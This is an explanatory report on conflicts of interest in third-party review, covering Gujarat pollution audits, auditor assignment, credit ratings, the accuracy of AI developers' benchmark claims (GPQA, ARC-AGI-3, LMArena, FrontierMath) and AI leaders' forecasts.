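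Publishing the evidence is not always enough. In the dice experiments, many people took the worse die even though they could see both prize lists. Most readers lack the time or skill to repeat the work behind a technical claim, so they depend on a few people who can. The evidence must also be complete, since a seller who publishes data from only the best test discloses very little about the others.

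If an AI benchmark carries a notice that a developer paid for it, as OpenAI did for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, readers learn that the scores of the developer's models might be too high. They don't learn whether the developer saw the questions or how many times it ran the test before publishing a score. The same notice could appear on a benchmark the developer has never seen and on one whose answers it has. Readers who subtracted five points in both cases would be unfair to the developer in the first case and might subtract too little in the second.

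A published test protocol could answer those questions. It would specify the exact model version, prompts, tools, number of runs and scoring rule, and list who had seen the test questions beforehand. If the developer had published the best of several runs, readers could correct for that or ask for the average. Another laboratory could also repeat the test. If the benchmark's owner keeps the test questions secret to stop developers training on them, an independent body would have to hold the questions and run the test.

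The funding notice may still help by making the benchmark's owner less willing to take the money, as in *Nothing to Declare*. But a developer can't give up its interest in its own model, and readers already know about that interest. For scores that developers report themselves, the protocol is therefore much more useful than such a notice.

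## What happens when the firm under review no longer picks or pays the reviewer?

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. A stronger remedy is to stop the firm under review from choosing or paying its reviewer. The best evidence that this can work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers randomly chose which factories would lose control over their auditors. The evidence from finance is weaker because it comes from national reforms and from comparisons between firms that earn their money in different ways.

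### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same factory, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

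Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233 in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but these back-checks were unannounced.
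- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy score averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor whose readings were too high for one pollutant and too low for another could still score well. The score therefore rewarded low bias more directly than accuracy.

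Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two groups. The bottom row combines all the pollutants measured, and some of its figures are calculated from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditor | Old rules: back-check | New rules: auditor | New rules: back-check |
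|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles at 75% to 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | about 85% | 56% | about 67% | about 62% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. They tended to report figures just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. False reports of this kind were about 80% less common under the new rules, though some auditors clearly still skewed their figures. The researchers picked many of the old-rules factories for back-checks because the factories' auditors also worked under the new rules, so the 29% may not hold for every auditor in the state.

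About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. Better audits helped because the regulator was willing to act on bad results. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

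### Why the same auditors matter

To test whether the new rules had simply attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so a change in who did the audits can't explain the result.

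The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare auditors' readings directly with back-checks. Across all firms, the new rules removed nearly 70% of the understatement. The estimate for the same firm under both sets of rules was somewhat smaller, and an effect of that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. There were too few factories to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the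 work.

Two comparisons give some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might now check any factory. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes.

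Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, while doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 more than skipping it.

In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. Its account doesn't mention paying auditors from a central fund or rewarding accuracy, and gives no results from the new system. Later results would be valuable because the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people double-checking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

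### Assigned auditors in Italy and South Korea

Financial auditing has no close equivalent of the Gujarat experiment. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) noted little research on clients' power to hire and fire auditors, apart from one laboratory experiment. The nearest real cases are reforms that took the choice of auditor away from the client.

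Italian mayors used to choose their own municipalities' auditors. A 2011 reform replaced this with random assignment, as Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that municipalities then improved their surpluses and repaid more debt, largely because they raised more tax. The gains were largest where mayors had been most likely to have influence over their auditors, which suggests that independence was responsible. They were also larger where the auditor had more expertise, so random assignment may help less when the assigned auditor knows too little. Vannutelli measured municipal finances, which provide only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate.

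South Korea changed who chooses the auditor, but the company still pays. Since 2019, a company subject to the rule may choose its auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that these appointments were associated with better financial reporting, measured mainly by how much companies smoothed their profits from year to year. An earlier Korean study, *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009), found that companies with appointed auditors relied less on accounting judgements that can be used to flatter profits.

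Companies dispute that the regulator's choice of auditor made the difference, arguing that the prospect of a new auditor was enough, whoever chose it. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that this kind of accounting had already fallen in 2019 at companies due to receive an appointed auditor the following year. The companies' argument is plausible, since managers have a reason to clean up their books before a new auditor examines them. The wider reforms also made audits more expensive. The average audit fee for listed companies more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, partly because new rules on audit hours made audits longer.

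### Analyst research that companies pay for

Small companies often struggle to attract stock analysts, and some pay a research firm to cover them. The resulting reports seem to have been useful, even though this looks like a worse conflict than the one at investment banks, because the company under review pays for the report itself. Kirk (2011), in *Research for sale*, collected paid-for reports from 1999 to 2006, when more than 500 listed US companies bought coverage. Share prices moved when the reports came out, so investors apparently learned something from them. After coverage began, the companies attracted more institutional investors and ordinary analysts, and their shares became easier to trade.

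Investors can react to hype, so a price reaction doesn't prove that a report was right. Billings, Buslepp and Huston (2014), in *Worth the hype*, therefore tracked shares over the following year. Those with favourable paid-for recommendations kept rising, and those with unfavourable ones kept falling. They also found no significant bias in the analysts' earnings forecasts for the next two years, and no significant difference in quality from comparable research by banks and brokers. Matching that research is a modest standard, given the bias in banks' recommendations.

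Kirk's results were strongest for a research firm that had adopted policies in advance to limit its conflicts of interest. Such policies may make paid-for research more honest, or they may only lead investors to trust it more. Because this was a single firm, better analysts could also explain the result. Companies that buy coverage may also have unusually good news to share, so the results don't show what would happen if every company bought coverage.

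### Agencies that investors pay

S&P was stricter when investors paid it, before 1974. An investor-paid agency may also make its competitors' ratings more accurate. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings followed credit risk more closely after Egan-Jones, which charged investors, began to cover the same companies. Competition from Fitch, which charges issuers, had the opposite effect. This may be because an agency that issuers don't pay can expose an inflated rating without losing a client.

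But investors have interests of their own. Insurers, which can hold less capital against highly rated bonds, gain most when such a bond also pays high interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, looked for signs that Egan-Jones's ratings of US corporate bonds from 2013 to 2015 served this interest. Among bonds in the same capital category, those in the top quarter for yield were more likely to receive a better rating than those in the bottom quarter, after allowing for differences in the bonds and the companies that issued them. This is suspicious because a higher yield usually means that investors see more risk. Moody's ratings did not show the pattern. Even at Egan-Jones, the result for the second-highest quarter could be due to chance, and the main test covered only 89 companies.

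A subscriber that has bet on a company's fortunes may also prefer a convenient rating to an accurate one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* describes an experiment in which business students acted as rating analysts. They gave higher ratings when an important client stood to gain from a company's success, and lower ratings when the client stood to gain from its failure. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. The students weren't professional analysts, but the situation was realistic. In 2013 the SEC punished Egan-Jones for falsely saying that it didn't know which way its subscribers had bet. Its founder, who was also its main analyst, had received that information at least three times.

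Removing a bad incentive also doesn't give an agency the skill to rate accurately. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, points to the period from mid-2007 to mid-2009, when banks had almost stopped issuing securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). S&P had virtually no new fees to win from such securities but still kept many of its old ratings too high. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS expected losses on 292 of the 400 bonds in a leading market index. S&P still rated about a third of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 that it rated AAA. More of the bonds eventually defaulted than the UBS analysts had expected.

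Lucas concludes that S&P had lost the ability to judge credit after decades when it could make money without that ability. That may be part of the explanation, but the case is not a clean test because S&P still earned fees from issuers in other markets, and a rapid downgrade would have meant admitting an embarrassing mistake. Lucas also relies partly on his own research at UBS to show what S&P should have known.

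### The US plan to assign rating agencies

After the financial crisis, the US came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In 2008 New York's attorney general had reached an agreement that made agencies charge upfront for ratings but still let issuers choose the agency. In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board under the SEC that would choose which agency gave each structured product its first rating. The Senate passed their amendment by a wide margin. *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015) recounts that the rating industry protested and that Congress removed the plan from the final Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis.

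The Act instead required the SEC to conduct a study and then set up an assignment system as it judged "necessary or appropriate", which left it free not to set one up. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 study compared assignment with two milder options but recommended only a roundtable as a next step. At the roundtable in May 2013, S&P's president and most of the other industry speakers opposed assignment, according to the Star Tribune's *Franken's plan for ratings reform finds no SEC consensus* (2013). The industry preferred to add ratings that nobody had ordered, while still letting banks pick their own agencies.

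The two senators urged the SEC to act that July, without success. An SEC advisory committee reconsidered assignment in 2019 and 2020 but declined to recommend it, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Nationally Recognized Credit Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Securitization* (2021). Not all of the committee's members came from the rating industry; the chair of its ratings subcommittee, McGarrity (2021), managed investments for Colorado's public pension fund. Strategic Finance's *Approach to bond rating under scrutiny* describes one of the committee's recommendations, that companies should disclose when they depart from best practice in choosing an agency. Disclosure would make shopping for ratings easier to see but would not stop it.

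Lobbying helped defeat the plan, but some of the objections were reasonable. The SEC's study warned that issuers could still hire other agencies to supplement the assigned rating, so some shopping would continue. Some agencies might also refuse to take part. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued that agencies would do less to improve their methods if better methods no longer won them business. A board could address this by giving more assignments to agencies with better records, much as Gujarat paid accurate auditors more. Dyess expects a board to cause new problems but still considers it the best option, because only a board would directly break the link between issuer and agency.

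### Choice, payment, checking and reward

The evidence covers four separate elements: who chooses the reviewer, who pays, whether anyone checks the work, and whether accuracy earns a reward.

| Evidence | Element it speaks to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, whole experiment | All four together | Can't separate them |
| Gujarat, start of the second year | Reward | Not randomised |
| Gujarat, auditors with a recent back-check | Checking | Not randomised |
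| Italian municipalities | Choice | Measured finances, not audit accuracy |
| South Korean companies | Choice | Improvement began before the new auditors arrived |
| Company-paid analyst research | Payment | Companies decided whether to buy it |
| Investor-paid ratings | Payment, and choice by investors | Investors may also want inflated ratings |
| S&P's subprime ratings, 2007 to 2009 | Payment | S&P still earned fees from other issuers |

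The case for changing only who pays is the weakest. Company-paid research was better than its funding would suggest, and investors sometimes wanted inaccurate results as much as issuers did. A central fund avoids the problems of both company and investor payment only if whoever controls it wants accurate reports.

Checking the reviewers' work may be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy outside pollution control. In Gujarat, a college could repeat a reading about ten days later with the same type of equipment. Nobody can check a bond rating or a claim about catastrophic risk from AI so quickly. Random assignment could still protect reviewers from pressure in those cases, but it would be hard to tell which reviewers deserved a bonus.

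## How accurate are developers' and vendors' claims about what their AI can do?

Developers' scores are mostly accurate on tests that other people can rerun. The best direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, an exam of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, with its own measurements of the same models.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
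|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI also looked at Mistral Large, but its developer had published no score of its own, so that comparison is not evidence about developers' honesty.

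The seven gaps add up to 8.0 points, an average of about +1.1. The squares of their standard errors add up to 51.2, and the square root of that sum (7.2) divided by seven gives a standard error of about 1.0 for the average. Chance could easily produce an average gap of 1.1. The figures are compatible with anything from developers understating their scores by about one point to overstating them by about three.

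That range is rough. It leaves out random variation in the developers' own runs, which would widen it. But the true range may be narrower, because much of Epoch AI's standard error seems to come from the small number of questions, and the developers used the same questions. Six of the seven gaps are positive. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, at least six of the seven would fall on the same side about one time in eight. Slight inflation is therefore quite possible, and a developer would have to add roughly four to six points to a single score for this test to detect it.

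Epoch AI tested only the best model it had measured from each developer. Its result for an older model, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, matched the developer's claim less closely. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an error of three points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings, but couldn't confirm this because benchmark reports often omit them.

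### Larger gaps on other tests

A wider comparison found more inflation. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) matched developers' scores with outside measurements for 194 model-test pairs across 15 tests. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The study was the work of one fellow in an AI safety research programme. Donahue's *About This Project* (2026) reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

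The figure may be unreliable. Donahue used AI models to decide which scores belonged together, and SPAR's *How We Built This* mentions an audit that found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards certain model versions. The same page describes a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0.

Even if the five-point figure is correct, exaggeration would not explain the whole gap, because outside testers also make mistakes, and most of these lower the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes what can go wrong. Testers often reach a model through another company's servers, which may cut an answer short or return an error, and a missing answer counts as wrong. When the model works as an agent, its score also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's result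 on a popular coding test by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. GPQA Diamond needs no scaffold, which may be why its gaps are so small.

Developers know how to get the best results from their own models and have good reason to try. Their scores therefore tend to show a model's best performance, while outsiders' scores show how it performs with ordinary or unskilled use. A customer's results could fall anywhere between the two.

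### One model, two scores

A recent example involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out for itself. The non-profit ARC Prize, which owns the test, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses (much the same as scaffolds). ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The test cost $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher score and described the test as saturated.

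OpenAI had reasonable grounds for its choice. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other compressed long conversations so that the model could continue. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind if every customer could use them and if "the settings and the cost are clearly reported", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

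The 99.9% score is accurate, and may be the more useful one for a customer who will use those features. But comparing it with a rival's score from the standard harness is misleading. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of result, so readers can compare scores of the same kind.

OpenAI also changed several figures in the announcement during and after the launch. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the page. A hallucination rate is how often a model makes things up, so lower is better.

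| Published figure | First version, 3 September | That evening | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's score on the mathematics test stayed at 97.6% while Fable's fell from 87.8% to 78%, so for a while Astra's lead was about twice as large as in the first version. These scores are less precise than they look, because the hardest tier of FrontierMath has 41 private problems. Each is worth 2.4 points, so Fable's drop amounted to four problems.

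OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, such as one that raised Fable's score on a healthcare test from 56.6% to 58.1%. That makes a plan to make Astra look better less likely, though most readers would have seen the evening version. The announcement also carried a disclaimer that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI was openly publishing the best of several results.

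### Choosing what to compare

A developer can report its own score accurately and still mislead readers by comparing it with a weak competitor's. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with OpenAI's figures for the original GPT-4, which was by then a year old. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the tests for which both had scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it compared scores obtained under different conditions. It reported 88.7% on a general knowledge exam after letting the model reason step by step, while its rivals' scores came from tests without that help. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o, but a reader could easily miss that the other models had been tested differently.

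Developers often compare their models against scores copied from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Twenty-two took some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, and only eight reran every comparison model under the same conditions. Sometimes a developer has to copy a score because it can't run the rival's model. But a small lead over a copied score may reflect only a difference in test conditions. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) argues that claims to be the best often rest on marginal differences in an average.

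*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a move by developers from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs that highlight selected tests. In peer review, a reviewer could have asked for the missing comparisons.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

LMArena's leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. An AI model that leads another by 38 points wins about 55% of the time against it.

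LMArena's leaderboard let companies test unreleased versions of their models privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten. LMArena published scores only for models that developers later released, so a company could pick its best performer without the public seeing the other scores.

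To find out how much this might help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who tests several versions and publishes only the best score benefits from errors within that margin. The main disagreement is over how much this raises scores. LMArena calculates that even 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Singh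 and colleagues suggest much larger gains, but their simulation's results depend on how much they assume the versions vary. They also report its result inconsistently, once as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and once as about 50 points from twenty.

The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, reporting only the better score of two identical models would raise the result by about 6 points on average, and reporting the best of 27 would raise it by about 20. With three times as many votes, these gains would shrink by about 40%. LMArena's estimate is therefore plausible for a model with many votes, but a new model could gain enough to pass several rivals during the weeks when it gets the most publicity.

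LMArena has a better argument when the versions really differ. If private testing helps a company find its best model, the high score is deserved, provided the company then releases that model. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Meta admitted promoting Llama 4 with a score from a different version than the one it gave developers. Forlini instead reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms and had little to do with Llama 4, but he had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing to former colleagues.

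Llama 4 Maverick also had the largest gap in the GPQA comparison, but that gap, 2.8 points, was within the margin of error. Checking its GPQA score would not have revealed the main problem, which was Meta's choice of which model to enter for which test.

Singh and several co-authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. LMArena isn't neutral either, but it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. That should correct scores that were high by luck, but customers still won't know whether they are getting the model that earned the score.

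### OpenAI's mathematics benchmark

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath test, while most rival models solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

The gap looked worse because OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and did not get it until around the time of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

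There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, though in theory it could have, and results from another test suggest a simpler explanation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compared the December model with the released one on an older set of puzzles that OpenAI did not own. The December model had scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power, while the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not use as much computing power as in December. Because o3's score fell by a similar proportion on a test OpenAI did not own, its higher score on the first test probably didn't come from training on the answers. The comparison is imperfect because the December model had trained on most of the public data for the ARC Prize puzzles.

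The 25% figure may therefore have been accurate, but for a system that nobody could buy. A customer who took it in December to describe a coming product would have expected too much.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding mistakes in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The mistakes made every developer's earlier scores partly wrong, even those reported honestly. Epoch AI says in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's special access has "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models, and it has promised to keep ownership of its future tests. To its credit, it published the unflattering o3 score while OpenAI was still paying it for more problems.

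### Does a high score mean more useful work?

Customers mostly want to know whether AI will save them time or money, which even an accurate test score may not show. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 benchmarks and concluded that many do not measure the skill they are meant to measure, as Gizmodo reported in *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes an audit of problems that a model had failed to solve reliably on a widely used coding test. Nearly 60% of those problems had serious defects, which would make models look worse than they are. Another audit found that weak checks had accepted wrong answers to about one in five of the problems that leading agents were credited with solving, which would make the agents look better than they are.

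Vendors prefer to quote productivity studies, some of which are sound within their limits. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers from GitHub and its owner Microsoft, with Mert Demirer of MIT, asked 95 programmers to write a small web server. Those who had GitHub's Copilot tool finished 55.8% faster. The experiment was randomised, but a short, self-contained task like this suits an AI tool unusually well.

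In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still relevant. A vendor that surveys its happy customers could report their answers faithfully and still be wrong about the time saved.

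The choice of measure matters even more in a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers were doing about twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra effort may have gone into larger or better releases. People also still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong, and writing code faster doesn't speed those up much. Demirer worked on both this study and the GitHub experiment, so the difference in their results is hard to attribute to researchers' sympathies. An employer deciding how many programmers to hire would do better to start from the 30% increase in releases, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the 180%.

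### The mathematical claims that held

The boldest claims of 2026 were among the most accurate. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours that the equations can break down, producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October OpenAI solved half of another prize problem by proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

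Both results came with computer-checked proofs. Such a proof gives every step in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program accepts it only if each step follows from the previous ones. A sceptic therefore doesn't have to trust OpenAI, its model or its choice of test conditions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result, but that takes far less work than checking the whole argument. The proofs are correct, and a committee of five outside experts also accepted the Yang–Mills result in November.

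The disputes have been about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's use of its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The Yang–Mills committee said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which the proof rests. Proof checkers cannot settle these questions. For Navier–Stokes, the evidence is in private conversations and OpenAI's records, and the answer affects how much of the achievement investors should attribute to its models.

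OpenAI had been careless with such claims before. In October 2025, one of its executives, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about. Weil, who had offered no new proofs to check, deleted the post within a few days.

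An outsider can partly correct for OpenAI's choice of examples by starting from a list of problems instead of a list of successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, starts from the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results, while the earlier record for a whole year was four. OpenAI's models therefore had real mathematical ability, whatever the company left out of its announcements.

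### Claims that nobody can rerun

The record so far fits the prediction that developers distort reproducible results least and have more freedom in choosing what to test, publish and emphasise. It can't confirm the prediction's other part, that claims nobody can check are the least accurate, because comparisons like Epoch AI's cover only claims that can be checked.

OpenAI measured Astra's hallucination rate with an internal test, and the figure halved and then doubled within about a day. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test and omits even the number of questions. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is large or noise. The change would be about two answers on a test of 100 questions and 220 on a test of 10,000.

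Outside checks are also less common than the attention to famous benchmarks suggests. Only eight of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* included any third-party evaluation, although open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to test. The seven developers in the GPQA comparison knew that Epoch AI and others would soon rerun that benchmark, so their accuracy on it is weak evidence that their figures from tests only they can run are also accurate.

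## How good are AI company leaders' forecasts?

A dated prediction by the head of an AI company is the closest thing in AI to an analyst's earnings forecast, because anyone can later compare it with what happened. The parallel is loose, because an analyst forecasts someone else's profits, while Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic can push his own company towards the outcome he predicted. Accounting rules also define profit, but there are no such rules for deciding whether an AI is "smarter than any one human".

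### Nine forecasts that have fallen due

The table lists nine forecasts of what AI will do by the end of 2026 or earlier, made by companies that train leading models or by their leaders. Six are from jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection on the forum LessWrong, and are all the forecasts there that fit these criteria. Four of those six concern 2026, and jessicata chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out. The table's other three forecasts are well known but missing from the collection: the second half of Amodei's prediction about code, Altman's about AI agents, and OpenAI's target for an AI "research intern". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is absent because his forecasts in the collection run to 2030 or later.

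A forecast is "early" if the predicted date arrived before the event happened, and "late" if the event happened first. A forecast hedged with "may" counts like any other, because otherwise it could never be wrong.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | It did not happen | Early |
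| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Companies used agents, but nobody agrees on how much output had to change | Too vague |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | About 40% | Early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Nearly all at Anthropic, but not everywhere | Early |
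| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), 2025 | AI writes "most of the code" for some of Meta's AI work | 2026 | Only Meta can count it | Unscored |
| Musk, 2025 | "Digital superintelligence" that year, or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Musk now gives the end of 2027 for a similar milestone | Early |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), 2025 | AI acts "over infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | No test could show this | Too vague |
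| OpenAI, 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, "more significant" ones from 2028 | 2026 | AI solved major open problems in 2026 | Late |
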